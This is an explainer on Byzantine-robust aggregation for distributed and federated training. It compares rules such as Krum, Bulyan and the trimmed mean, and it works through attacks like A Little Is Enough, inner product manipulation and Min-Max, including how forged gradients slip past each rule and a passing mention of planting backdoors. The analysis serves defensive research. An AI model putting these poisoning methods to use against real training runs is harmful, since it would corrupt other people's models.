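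The trimmed mean does slightly worse against this attack. It discards the four largest honest values along with the four corrupt ones, so training stalls near 0.40σ. The proven bounds on κ allow far larger errors, up to about 2.7σ for the median and 1.6σ for the trimmed mean, because they cover every arrangement of honest vectors, not just bell-shaped noise.

### The smallest possible κ

Allouah and colleagues' coefficients are upper bounds, so a rule with a larger published κ may be no worse than one with a smaller κ. In February 2026, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues proposed a sharper measure, κ*, which is the smallest κ for which the inequality holds. It equals the largest ratio of squared error to honest variance that any arrangement of vectors can produce.

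For every rule, κ* is at least f/(n − 2f). The proof, which Allouah and colleagues also give, uses a set of messages that could have come from different groups of honest workers. Suppose 16 of 20 workers send 0 and four send 1. The 16 might be the honest workers, and since they all agree, a robust rule must output 0. But the honest workers might instead be the four that sent 1 and 12 of those that sent 0. Their average is then 0.25 and their variance is 0.1875. The output's squared error is 0.0625, and its ratio to the variance is one-third, which equals f/(n − 2f) for n = 20 and f = 4. With nine corrupt workers out of 20, the bound is 4.5.

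Krum cannot come close to this limit. Suppose nine honest workers send 1, seven honest workers send 0, and the four corrupt workers also send 0. Zeros then outnumber ones 11 to 9, and Krum outputs 0. The honest average is 9/16, so the squared error is 1.29 times the honest variance. Both medians also output 0 here, so they have the same error.

Krum's upper bound follows from the overlap between two groups. Bareilles and colleagues define a vector's score as its average squared distance to its n − f nearest vectors, counting itself. On average, two honest vectors are a squared distance of twice the honest variance apart, so the winning score is at most twice the variance. The winner's 16 nearest vectors and the 16 honest vectors must share at least 12 members, since there are only 20 vectors in total. The winner is close to those 12, and those 12 cannot be far from the honest average. Adding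 the two distances gives

κ* ≤ (16/12)(√2 + 1)² ≈ 7.77

or, in general, (√2 + 1)²(n − f)/(n − 2f). Allouah and colleagues had 6 in place of (√2 + 1)² ≈ 5.83, which gives 8 for the same numbers.

MultiKrum averages several vectors, so an attacker needs a different method. Suppose 12 honest workers send 0, four honest workers send −1, and the four corrupt workers send a number just below 1. The corrupt vectors are slightly closer to the centre than the honest outliers, so they get slightly better scores. MultiKrum with m = 16 keeps the corrupt vectors and discards the honest outliers. Its output is about 0.25, while the honest average is −0.25, and the squared error approaches 1.33 times the variance.

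The upper bound for MultiKrum with m = 16 is 4.43. It is lower than Krum's because at most four of the 16 vectors are corrupt, so averaging dilutes their effect. The paper's Theorem 1 prints the upper bound with the inequality reversed, but the proof makes the intended direction clear. With 20 workers, four of them corrupt, averaging gives a bound below the general one of 7.77 only when m is at least 10.

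Gaucher and colleagues propose a rule based on the Huber estimator, a classical statistic that limits the influence of distant points. They prove a better coefficient for this rule, with κ at most 2f/(n − 3f), so the guarantee holds only if fewer than a third of the workers are corrupt. The table compares the rules for 20 workers, four of them corrupt.

| Rule | κ* is at least | κ* is at most |
|---|---|---|
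| Any rule | 0.33 | no general limit |
| Huber-type rule | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.33 | 2.67 |
| MultiKrum, m = 16 | 1.33 | 4.43 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.29 | 7.11 |
| Geometric median | 1.29 | 7.11 |
| Krum | 1.29 | 7.77 |

The ranges for Krum and MultiKrum overlap, so these bounds do not prove that MultiKrum is more robust, although its smaller upper bound is consistent with its better results in experiments. The table does show that the Huber-type rule has a smaller κ* than Krum, MultiKrum or either median, because its upper bound of 1.00 is below their lower bounds.

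The differences are larger when few workers are corrupt. With one corrupt worker in 1,000, κ* is still about 1 for Krum, because a single worker can decide the outcome when the group is evenly divided. For the trimmed mean it is at most 0.006. To fix Krum and the medians, Allouah and colleagues proposed that the server replace each vector with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours before applying the rule. This reduces the honest variance to at most 8f/(n − f) of its original value. With one corrupt worker in 1,000 the reduction is more than a hundredfold, but with four in 20 the factor is 2, so the bound does not guarantee any reduction.

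### Who proved that MultiKrum is robust?

In 2019, Damaskinos and colleagues announced a proof that MultiKrum has weak Byzantine resilience. Bareilles and colleagues nevertheless describe their 2026 result as the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, and write that no theoretical guarantees were available before. It is odd that they do not discuss the earlier proof, since El Mhamdi co-wrote both papers and the 2026 paper cites the 2019 one as an example of practitioners preferring MultiKrum.

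The two papers claim different properties. The 2019 theorem is about (α, f)-resilience, so it holds only if the honest gradients are independent and unbiased, with little noise. Like Krum's guarantee, it stops holding near a solution. It also applies only when m ≤ n − f − 2, which means at most 14 vectors when four of 20 workers are corrupt. The 2026 theorem bounds the error for any honest vectors and applies for m up to n − f, or 16 in the same example.

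The 2019 proof also has a gap. It relies on the claim that if each selected vector points within a certain angle of the true gradient, so does their average. To show this, the proof applies a step from the Krum proof to the selected vector with the worst score. That step requires the vector with the best score of all, so it does not hold for m > 1. The formula for η also has different denominators in the theorem and the proof. With m = 14, η is about 8.6 in the theorem and 9.55 in the proof.

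The 2026 paper therefore appears to be right that it gives the first proof of (f, κ)-robustness, though its statement that no guarantees had existed leaves out a published theorem. The newer result also establishes what the 2019 proof was meant to. Because the honest average has mean g, bounding the distance between F and that average keeps E[F] within √κ·σ of g. The direction requirement then holds whenever √κ·σ < ‖g‖, and the same bound limits the size of F. For MultiKrum with m = 16, √κ is at most about 2.1, so the noise σ can be nearly half the length of the gradient, instead of about a tenth.

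## Why can training converge under a robust rule and still produce a useless model?

A small κ still leaves an attacker free to concentrate the error in one parameter. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) argued in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* that the attacker's freedom to do this grows with the size of the model. The attacker can use this freedom to steer training to a model that does not work, even if training converges.

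### How a large error hides in a distance

Krum compares gradients by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences over all d coordinates. If two honest gradients differ by 0.01 on each of a million coordinates, they are √(1,000,000 × 0.01²) = 10 apart. A vector that matches one of them on 999,999 coordinates and differs by 10 on the last is also 10 away from it. Krum's distance is the same in both cases, although the difference on that last coordinate is a thousand times larger in the second.

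Krum therefore ignores most of what the workers send. With 20 workers, it chooses a gradient using only the 190 distances between pairs of gradients, however many parameters the model has. *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this to save computation. The server compresses each gradient into a few random combinations of its coordinates and measures distances between the compressed vectors. If squared distances may be off by 50% and the method may fail 1% of the time, the paper's formula gives about 2,200 combinations for 20 workers, even for a model with billions of parameters. The paper excludes the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean from this method because mixing the coordinates destroys the information those rules need.

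To exploit Krum, the attacker estimates the true gradient g as well as it can, adds a number λ to one coordinate and sends the result. Suppose the noise in honest gradients is independent across coordinates, with standard deviation s in each, so that σ = s√d. When d is large, any two honest gradients are about √2·σ apart, because each contains its own noise. If the attacker knows g exactly, its vector has no noise and lies about √(σ² + λ²) from each honest gradient. Whenever λ is below σ, the attacker's vector is closer to the honest gradients than they are to one another, and Krum selects it.

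A single corrupt worker can do this, as El Mhamdi and colleagues claimed. With a million parameters, σ is 1,000 times s, so the worker can shift its target coordinate by almost 1,000 standard deviations. It doesn't need to see the other workers' gradients if it has the same data and extra computing power. Using a mini-batch 100 times as large as an honest worker's reduces the noise in its gradient to σ/10, and λ can then be as large as 0.995σ.

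### Convergence to a bad model

This attack is consistent with the convergence proofs because they show only that the true gradient becomes small, which in a neural network can also happen at a useless model. An attacker who pushes one parameter to an extreme value can move training towards such a model while gradient descent continues normally on the other parameters.

Over T rounds, the attacker can move the parameter by about γTλ, where γ is the learning rate. In the example with honest gradients 10 apart, σ is about 7, so a lone attacker can move one parameter by about 35 in 50 rounds if γ is 0.1, and by about 3.5 if γ is 0.01. A lower learning rate therefore reduces the damage from an attack of fixed length, but it protects less if the attacker stays for the whole run, because honest training also slows down.

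Recovery can be slow even after the attacker leaves. In a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, each class has a bias, a parameter that raises or lowers its score for every input. The honest gradient for this bias is never larger than 1. If an attacker pushes the bias by 7 per round for 50 rounds, honest gradients need at least 350 rounds at the same learning rate to undo the change. Other parameters may never recover. A large negative bias can switch off a hidden unit for every input, and in common network designs a unit that is always off has a gradient of zero.

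Weak Byzantine resilience guarantees only that training reaches a flat region of the loss, where the model may still be useless. For strong resilience, Damaskinos and colleagues also require the server's vector to lie within about 1/√d of some correct gradient in every coordinate. This rules out a large push on one parameter. However, the condition applies to a single round, so it does not by itself guarantee a good final model. Errors of 1/√d on all d coordinates form an error vector of length 1, and an attacker may be able to repeat them in every round.

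### Fifty epochs of attack

El Mhamdi and colleagues tested the attack on Krum and on the medoid, the received vector with the smallest sum of unsquared distances to the others. On MNIST, they used 30 honest workers and 27 Byzantine ones, which stopped attacking at epoch 50. The models trained under both rules were still ineffective at least 950 epochs later. An epoch is probably a single round here, as it is in *AGGREGATHOR*, a paper by the same three researchers and two colleagues.

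One experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, used 21 honest and 18 Byzantine workers. Krum's accuracy fell by 33%, and the medoid failed altogether.

Nearly half the workers in these experiments were Byzantine, so the results do not establish that one worker is enough. In both tests, f was the largest number that Krum's condition 2f + 2 < n allows. Having this many colluders helps the attack greatly because they can all send the same vector. With 57 workers, each Krum score covers 28 neighbours, and 26 of a forged vector's neighbours are copies at distance zero. In the idealised calculation above, Krum then selects a forged vector for any λ up to about 5.2σ, compared with σ for a lone attacker.

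The same calculation gives a limit of about 13.6σ for the medoid, because each honest vector's sum includes its distances to all 27 forged vectors. For the CIFAR-10 test, the limits are 4.2σ for Krum and 9.4σ for the medoid, which may explain why Krum did better.

The tests also provide little evidence that training can converge to a useless model when Krum's convergence guarantee holds. For 57 workers with 27 corrupt, η is about 209, so the guarantee requires the noise to be less than 1/209 of the gradient's length. Gradients from ordinary mini-batches are unlikely to be that accurate, so the tests are mainly evidence that Krum fails under realistic noise. If the gradients were that accurate, the attacker's push could be at most about a fortieth as long as the gradient. Such a push could still overwhelm one coordinate, but it would need many more rounds to move the parameter as far.

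### Bulyan

El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed Bulyan, a rule that first compares whole vectors and then checks each coordinate:

1. The server runs Krum, moves the selected vector to a shortlist and repeats the process on the remaining vectors until the shortlist has n − 2f members.
2. For each coordinate, the server finds the median of the shortlisted values and averages the n − 4f values closest to it.

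With 20 workers, four of them corrupt, the shortlist has 12 vectors, at least eight of which are honest. The honest values form a majority in every coordinate, so the median lies between the smallest and largest honest values. The server then averages the four values closest to the median. If the four corrupt workers have added a huge number to one coordinate, their values are far from the median and the server drops them.

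An attacker's less extreme values survive the second stage only if they are about as close to the median as the honest values are, so the error in each coordinate is at most on the order of the spread of the honest values. If the noise is spread evenly over the coordinates, this is about σ/√d, the bound that El Mhamdi and colleagues prove. The attacker can cause a larger error in a coordinate where the honest gradients are unusually noisy.

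The paper's abstract describes the improvement as a reduction in the attacker's leeway from at least √d to 1/√d. These two figures appear to use different units. The first treats the noise per coordinate as fixed, and the second treats the total noise σ as fixed. In the same units, the leeway falls from about σ to about σ/√d. That is a factor of √d, or a thousand for a model with a million parameters, rather than the factor of d obtained by comparing the two figures directly.

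Bulyan requires n to be at least 4f + 3, so it works only if fewer than a quarter of the workers are corrupt. A group of 20 workers can include at most four corrupt ones, and a group of ten at most one. *SpectralKrum* (2025), which proposes a different defence, points out that small groups may not meet this requirement.

*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) describes a version of Bulyan in which the server shortlists n − 2f − 2 vectors, then averages n − 4f − 2 values per coordinate. This is the longest shortlist for which Krum's condition holds every time the server picks a vector. At least one value must remain in the second stage, so n must be at least 4f + 3. Bulyan limits the damage to individual parameters, but the paper gives it the same noise condition as Krum, so it doesn't extend the region in which Krum's convergence guarantee holds.

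In the main test of Bulyan, El Mhamdi and colleagues used 30 honest and nine Byzantine workers, the most the rule permits in a group of 39. Training converged as if the server had used only honest gradients, though it needed larger mini-batches. The result is encouraging, but the attack was weaker than those that defeated Krum and the medoid, because 23% of the workers were Byzantine instead of nearly half. Bulyan could not have run with 27 Byzantine workers out of 57, since its limit for a group that size is 13.

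The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean also stop the attack on a single parameter. Both keep each coordinate within the range of the honest values, even when nearly half the workers are corrupt. Bulyan's first stage can still remove vectors that are far from the others overall, but its second stage protects each coordinate. Oddly, Zuo and colleagues list Bulyan among the rules that their compression can speed up, even though their method gives each worker a single weight for the whole gradient and so can reproduce only Bulyan's first stage.

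None of these rules eliminates the total error. A distortion of σ/√d on each of the d coordinates has a total length of σ. A later attack defeated Bulyan by keeping its changes small on each coordinate.

### How dimension enters the later guarantees

The bounds on κ in the previous section do not contain d, but the error they allow still depends on it because the honest variance is a sum over all coordinates, as Gaucher and colleagues point out. They instead compare the squared error with the variance in the direction where the honest gradients vary most. If the noise is equal in all directions, this variance is s², whereas the total is ds², so a rule with a good guarantee of this kind could have an error √d times smaller.

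Filtering rules have such guarantees. The server finds the direction in which the received vectors vary most, removes or downweights the vectors that lie far out along it, and repeats. Many copies of a forged vector with a large push on one coordinate would make the variance in that direction unusually large, so the filter would find them. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) contrasts filtering with the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median, whose worst-case errors grow with √d on this measure. According to the paper, modern networks typically have more than 2³⁰ parameters, about a billion, which makes √d more than 32,000.

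The gain is much smaller when there are few workers. Both papers measure the variance of the honest vectors that the server receives. 16 vectors can vary in at most 15 independent directions, so at least a fifteenth of their total variance must lie in one of these directions. The new measure can therefore tighten the bound on the error by a factor of at most √15, or about 3.9, even if the model has a billion parameters. The full factor of √d is possible only if there are more honest vectors than parameters.

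Filtering is also slow. The earlier methods that Lee and colleagues compare take time at least proportional to nd², which is impractical for a large network. Implementers can split each gradient into smaller chunks and filter them separately. But Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023) found in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* that this lets the attacker introduce an error into every chunk. If the chunk size is fixed, the total error again grows with √d. Their attack almost completely destroyed the models' performance.

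Lee and colleagues responded with RandEigen, a filter that uses a fast randomised method to find the direction of greatest variance. Its running time is nearly proportional to nd, so the server can process whole gradients. It was more than 300 times faster than the earlier filter at dimensions above 8,000, and it withstood the attack of Choudhary and colleagues. The proof assumes that fewer than one in 12 vectors are corrupt, though the filter also worked in tests with 20% corrupt. Lee and colleagues caution that an attack might succeed without biasing any single step very much, which strong resilience doesn't rule out either.

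Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, showed that large models can be vulnerable even when the loss is simple. He studied linear and logistic regression, which have bowl-shaped losses, and applied robust rules to the gradients of individual training examples. Each honest example in his setting has a random direction, so in high dimension its gradient is almost perpendicular to the direction the model should move. Poisoned examples can all point the same way, which makes each about √D times as influential as an honest one, where D is the number of parameters.

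Hoang proved that with H honest and P poisoned examples, an attacker can make any chosen model a stationary point of training if the number of parameters, D, is at least 169H²/P². This holds with high probability for the geometric median and for averages of capped gradients. With one poisoned example per 100 honest ones, the threshold is about 1.7 million parameters. At that size, the main theorem also requires about 150 billion honest examples. Hoang's variant for smaller datasets requires at least 728√(H ln D) poisoned examples.

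Using fewer parameters can therefore improve a model under attack, even though it limits what the model can learn. Hoang found this trade-off in experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. His proof depends on random, evenly spread data, so the threshold does not apply directly to neural networks.

Another approach is to keep all the parameters but aggregate each layer separately. In ordinary Krum, a layer with many parameters can dominate the distances and leave a small but important layer exposed. In *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via Layerwise aggregation and cosine distance*, García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2025) combined layer-by-layer aggregation with a distance based on the angle between gradients. This raised accuracy on image classification by up to 16%. They prove that layer-by-layer aggregation preserves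 (α, f)-resilience, but for Krum the noise condition must then hold in every layer, which is stricter than requiring it for the whole gradient.

Fine-tuning a large language model often reduces the number of trainable parameters anyway. In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026), the participants freeze the original model and train only low-rank adapters, pairs of thin matrices whose product changes a larger weight matrix. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries, but an adapter of rank 8 has only 65,536. The square root of the number of trainable parameters, √d, therefore falls from 4,096 to 256. If the noise per coordinate stays the same, the largest change an attacker can hide in one coordinate is 16 times smaller. But each adapter entry affects many weights at once, so the damage may not fall by the same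 factor.

Most of the evidence about very large models comes from formulas like these. Zuo and colleagues, for example, motivate their method with models of billions of parameters but test it on standard image datasets. *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote* (2025) describes very high dimension as a limitation of the standard theory in general. In its own method, workers send only the sign of each coordinate, so none can send a huge value, but the paper leaves open how vulnerable the method is when the model is extremely large.

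## How can corrupt gradients that resemble honest ones stop training?

Bulyan, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean all stop an attacker who changes one parameter by a conspicuous amount. The attacker can instead change every parameter by an inconspicuous amount. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, proposed an attack of this kind, in which the corrupt workers all send the same vector. Its value in coordinate j is

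μⱼ + z·sⱼ

where μⱼ is the mean of the honest values, sⱼ is their standard deviation, and z is a number the attacker chooses, usually below 2.

About 16% of honest values lie more than one standard deviation above the mean, so a forged value with z = 1 looks ordinary. But honest deviations largely cancel, while forged ones always have the same sign. Across all d coordinates, the forged deviations form a shift of length zσ, where σ is again the noise in a whole gradient. If σ equals the gradient's length, a shift with z = 1 is as long as the gradient, and the descent inequality no longer guarantees progress. In the one-parameter model, a server that used the forged vector in every round would move x to −zσ instead of 0.

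The attacker can estimate μⱼ and sⱼ without seeing the honest workers' gradients. It can use gradients its own workers compute honestly, provided they have the same kind of data as the others. In the preprint, the workers send updated parameters instead of gradients, but after one plain SGD step from a common starting point the two carry the same information. Baruch and colleagues also used small shifts to plant backdoors, hidden triggers that make the trained model give an answer the attacker chose.

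### How far can the attacker shift each value?

A larger z does more damage but makes the forged values easier to discard. Baruch and colleagues looked for the largest z at which the forged values would still be the median of all the values received. In their example, 24 of 50 workers are corrupt:

1. A majority of 50 is 26, so the attacker needs two honest values beyond its own 24. In general it needs k = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f.
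2. The preprint sets the share of values below the forged one to (n − k)/n = 48/50 = 0.96.
3. In a normal distribution, 96% of values lie less than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so z = 1.75.

The second step appears to contain a mistake. The two values beyond the forged ones must come from the 26 honest workers, so the share should be (n − f − k)/(n − f) = 24/26, or about 0.92, which gives z = 1.43. With z = 1.75, the chance that at least two honest values lie beyond the forged ones is only about 28%, although the preprint claims a high probability. With z = 1.43, it is about 60%.

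The authors seem to have corrected the formula before publication. In the published reviews of the NeurIPS 2019 version, a reviewer who suggests tidier notation writes the formula with n − f. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) gives limits of about 1.5 for the same example and 0.3 for four corrupt workers in ten. These are closer to the values from the formula with n − f (1.43 and 0.43) than to those from the preprint's formula (1.75 and 0.84).

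The mistake matters little if the server uses the plain median. Raising one input can never lower a median, so the attacker can send enormous values without weakening the attack. In the 50-worker example, enormous values would move the median by about 1.8 standard deviations on average. A limited shift helps against rules that discard distant vectors or values, such as Krum, Bulyan and the trimmed mean that Baruch and colleagues tested. Their version of the trimmed mean averages the n − 2f values closest to the median.

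### Results by defence

Baruch and colleagues trained two small image classifiers with 51 workers. On CIFAR-10, about 20% of the workers were corrupt and shifted every gradient coordinate by one standard deviation. The model reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. The table shows its accuracy under attack, calculated from the relative declines they report. The middle column gives an estimate of how far ten corrupt workers out of 51 move each rule's output if the noise in honest gradients is bell-shaped.

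| Rule | Estimated shift per coordinate | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.2 standard deviations | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.5 | 33% |
| Bulyan | up to 0.9 | 29% |
| Krum | 1.0 | 20% |

The robust rules did worse than averaging because they gave the forged vectors more weight. Averaging dilutes the 10 forged vectors with 41 honest ones. The forged values pull the median towards them, so the trimmed mean keeps them and discards honest values on the other side. Bulyan discards more honest vectors than the trimmed mean, though the estimate for Bulyan assumes that all 10 forged vectors reach the shortlist.

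Krum is the most vulnerable because it can select a forged vector outright. Each score covers 39 neighbours, but a forged vector has nine copies of itself at distance zero, so only 30 neighbours add to its score. With z = 1 and independent noise, its squared distance to an honest vector is σ² + σ² = 2σ², the same as between two honest vectors. The forged vector therefore scores 60σ², compared with 78σ² for an honest one.

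Another experiment suggests that the size of the shift explains most of the damage. Baruch and colleagues made all 51 workers shift their values and had the server average them. Accuracy fell to 28.4% with a shift of half a standard deviation and to 20.9% with a shift of one standard deviation. These figures are close to the results for the trimmed mean and Krum, whose outputs move by about the same amounts.

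On MNIST, 12 of the 51 workers shifted their values by 1.5 standard deviations. The ranking was the same, but the model was less sensitive to the shift. Even when every worker shifted by that much, accuracy fell only from 96.1% to 77.8%. Baruch and colleagues suggest that workers quickly agree on the right direction when the task is easy, which leaves attackers less noise to exploit. But the published abstract of *A little is enough* (2019) reports a 50% loss of accuracy on MNIST with fewer than a quarter of the workers corrupt, so the experiments probably changed between the two versions.

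In the preprint's main tests, the shifts were larger than its own formula allows. For 12 corrupt workers in 51, the formula gives z = 0.60, or 0.36 with n − f. The attack can therefore do harm even when the forged values are too far out to be the median. Larger shifts are easiest to justify for Bulyan, because its shortlist can contain a higher share of forged vectors than the original group. If all 12 forged vectors make the 27-vector shortlist, the preprint's formula allows z = 1.45.

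A server cannot safely respond by going back to averaging, because one worker could then control the average by sending a very long vector. Baruch and colleagues suggest that an attacker who doesn't know which aggregation rule the server uses could have one worker send such a vector and use the rest for small shifts.

One NeurIPS reviewer of *A Little Is Enough* asked whether it was a tautology to say that defences fail outside their assumptions. The objection is right about the theory, because Krum's guarantee for ten corrupt workers in 51 requires the noise to be less than about a twentieth of the gradient's length, and the attack needs high enough variance between the workers, according to the paper's published abstract. But ordinary mini-batches often violate the low-noise assumption, so the result still matters to anyone who wants to use these defences.

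Another reviewer pointed out that DRACO, a defence in which several workers compute the same gradients, does not rely on that assumption. However, DRACO requires the repeated work that Blanchard and colleagues had wanted to avoid. A third reviewer noted that the paper did not specify whether the 12 corrupt workers in the tests had used only their own data, as its claim about a non-omniscient attacker requires.

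### A small error in the wrong direction

A shift of z standard deviations ignores the gradient's direction, but an attacker with a good estimate of the gradient can aim directly against it. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) called this inner product manipulation. A step lowers the loss only if the server's vector F has a positive inner product with the true gradient g, and limiting the distance between F and g does not ensure this. For example, if g is 0.1 and the server's error can be as large as 0.2, F may be −0.1.

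Their example for the median has this result. Three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two corrupt workers send −4 and −2. The median of the five values is −0.1, which is within the range of the honest values, as guaranteed, but has the opposite sign from the honest mean.

Xie and colleagues therefore proposed a new definition of Byzantine tolerance, which requires ⟨g, E[F]⟩ ≥ 0. (α, f)-resilience already includes a stronger requirement, so theirs is less new than they suggest. It is also insufficient, since a rule that always outputs zero satisfies it. Their main contribution is to show how an attacker can exploit the noise when it is too large for Krum's guarantee to hold, which is always the case near a solution.

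### Why large reversed gradients defeat the median

The theorem on the median covers the largest minority of corrupt workers, n − 2f = 1. The honest gradients have the same mean g, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of at least s. If every coordinate of g satisfies

|gⱼ| < s/√(n − f − 1)

then the attacker can make the expected inner product negative. With 25 workers and 12 corrupt, the right-hand side is about 0.29s.

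To do this, the attacker sends values beyond all the honest ones, in the direction opposite to the true gradient. If gⱼ is positive, its 12 forged values are the lowest of the 25, so the median is the lowest of the 13 honest values. That value is negative if the noise is large enough.

For bell-shaped noise, the theorem's condition is much stricter than necessary. The lowest of 13 honest values is on average about 1.67s below the mean, so the attack reverses any coordinate with |gⱼ| below 1.67s. For very uneven noise, the theorem as stated is false. Suppose honest values are 0.05, except for one in 1,000 that is 10.05. The mean is 0.06 and the standard deviation is about 0.32, so the condition holds for 13 honest workers. But no honest value is negative, so the median cannot be negative. The proof wrongly applies a bound on the spread within a sample to the spread of the underlying distribution.

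Xie and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, each using mini-batches of 50 images. After training had made some progress, they replaced 12 honest gradients per round with −ε times the average of the other 13. The median failed for both positive values of ε they tried, 10 and 0.1. With ε = 0, training stopped making progress.

Vectors as short as these also work because of how the median is calculated, though this does not follow from the theorem. When 12 of 25 values are identical, the median equals that value unless all 13 honest values lie on the same side of it. They almost never do if the noise in a coordinate is much larger than the gradient, so the server uses the attacker's value in nearly every coordinate. If that value is zero, the parameter does not change. Large reversed values do more damage because they push the median to the edge of the honest range.

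### Why small reversed gradients defeat Krum

Krum easily rejects a long reversed vector, because it is far from every honest one. A short reversed vector can be closer to the honest vectors than they are to one another. Xie and colleagues give an example with nine workers. Six are honest and send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three are corrupt and send −0.1. Krum adds up the squared distances from each value to its four nearest neighbours and selects the value with the lowest total. The nearest neighbours of a corrupt value are the two other corrupt values, at distance zero, and then 0 and 0.02, so its score is 0.1² + 0.12² = 0.0244. The lowest honest score is 0.0304, so Krum selects −0.1. If the corrupt workers had sent −1 instead, Krum would have selected 0.14.

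The theorem on Krum covers the case n − 2f = 3, the largest number of corrupt workers that Krum allows. Let v̄ be the average of the honest gradients. The corrupt workers all send −εv̄, and the theorem has three conditions:

- Each honest gradient lies within a distance ‖v̄‖ of v̄.
- Any two honest gradients are at least ε‖v̄‖ apart.
- There are enough honest workers: n − f > 2(ε + 2)²/ε² + 2.

Krum then selects a forged vector. It scores each vector by its distances to its f + 1 nearest neighbours. A forged vector is identical to the f − 1 other forged vectors, so only two honest vectors add to its score, both within (2 + ε)‖v̄‖ of it. An honest vector is at least ε‖v̄‖ from all its neighbours, so its score grows with the number of workers and eventually exceeds the forged vector's.

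The bounds in this argument are crude. They require more than 20 honest workers for ε = 1 and more than 884 for ε = 0.1, although a shorter vector is usually easier to hide. In the CIFAR-10 test, only 14 of the 25 workers were honest, and Krum failed when the other 11 used an ε of 0.1, 0.5 or 1 but withstood the attack at ε = 10. Krum had looked safe earlier because the reversed gradients in Blanchard and colleagues' tests were all very long.

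### Do the attacks need almost half the workers?

Both of Xie and colleagues' theorems assume the largest number of corrupt workers that the rule can tolerate, and their tests use that number too. To calculate how much this matters, suppose that 25 workers have independent, bell-shaped noise, equally strong in every direction. The attacker sends very large reversed values against the median, and a very short, reversed copy of the true gradient against Krum. The table shows how small the gradient must be, relative to the noise, for each attack to succeed on average.

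| Corrupt workers out of 25 | Median reverses a coordinate if \|gⱼ\| is below | Krum selects the forged vector if ‖g‖ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05s | 1.0σ |
| 5 | 0.31s | 1.25σ |
| 11 | 1.2s | 3.3σ |

How much noise an attack on the median needs depends heavily on the number of corrupt workers. A single corrupt worker can reverse a coordinate only when the noise is about 20 times as large as the gradient, whereas 11 can do so even when the noise is slightly smaller. Krum is vulnerable to a single corrupt worker once the noise vector is longer than the gradient. Consistent with this, Baruch and colleagues found that accuracy under Krum on CIFAR-10 fell by a third with only 5% of the workers corrupt.

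Tests of Krum give some indication of how large the noise is in practice. Under the same assumptions, Krum selects a reversed vector of length ε‖g‖ sent by 11 workers if (1 + ε)‖g‖ is below 3.3σ. In tests by Xie and colleagues, Krum failed at ε = 1 but not at ε = 10, which suggests that the gradient was between 0.3 and 1.7 times as long as the noise. This estimate is rough because the ratio changes during training, but much of the range lies below the threshold for a single corrupt worker.

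*Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) compared the measured ratio of noise to gradient at different batch sizes with the limits that two robust rules, MultiKrum and MDA, require. MDA averages the most compact group of n − f vectors. The paper warns that the rules are vulnerable to the A Little Is Enough attack when the ratio exceeds these limits, and it describes the best achievable limit as an open question. Larger mini-batches and momentum both reduce the noise, and momentum has become the main defense against both attacks.

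### Attacks tuned to the rule

An attacker who knows the server's rule does not need a general formula for z or ε. In 2020, Fang and colleagues treated the choice of forged updates as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker tries to move the server's result as far as possible against the direction of honest training. *Fall of Empires* had already matched the length of the forged vector to the rule, but Fang and colleagues let the attacker compute that length.

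*XFED* (2026) describes two versions of its attack. In the version against Krum, the attacker forges a set of updates so that Krum selects one of them. The attacker can run Krum on its own machine, starting with a long reversed step and shortening it until Krum selects it. In the version against the trimmed mean and the median, the attacker places its values at or just beyond the edge of the honest range.

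Shejwalkar and Houmansadr introduced two attacks in 2021 that do not require knowledge of the aggregation rule. Each starts from the average of the honest gradients and moves as far in a harmful direction as a distance limit allows. In the Min-Max attack, the forged gradient can be no further from any honest gradient than the two most distant honest gradients are from each other. In the Min-Sum attack, the sum of squared distances from the forged gradient to the honest ones cannot exceed the largest such sum for any honest gradient.

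For honest vectors with equal, independent noise, both limits allow a push of about σ, the same length as in A Little Is Enough with z = 1. But Min-Max and Min-Sum let the attacker point the whole push directly against the gradient, instead of spreading it over the coordinates in proportion to their noise.

### How current rules fare

A Little Is Enough and inner product manipulation are now standard tests. *ByzFL* (2025), a library for robust training research, includes both, along with simpler attacks that reverse gradients or labels. Most recent results come from federated learning, in which the workers are devices or organisations that train on their own data. Honest workers' updates usually differ more in this setting than when machines share a dataset, which makes corrupt updates harder to detect.

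The pattern that Baruch and colleagues found in 2019 persists. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) tested the A Little Is Enough attack on CIFAR-10 with four of ten workers corrupt. Accuracy was 14.8% with MultiKrum and 31.8% with the median. The paper's own method, FedTether, reached 56.6%, almost the same as plain averaging.

Four corrupt workers in ten is one more than Krum's original condition allows, so MultiKrum's result is partly due to using it outside its limits. But the robust rules also did badly with three corrupt workers. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, accuracy was 20.2% with MultiKrum and 23.4% with the median, compared with 35.5% for averaging. All the methods did well on MNIST.

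In a larger test, the server drew 20 workers per round from a pool of 50, of which 15 were corrupt. MultiKrum averaged 22.5%, with a standard deviation of almost 14 points. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* attributes the instability to the changing number of corrupt workers in each draw. This is a practical problem for any rule that depends on f, because a sample can contain a much larger share of corrupt workers than the pool does.

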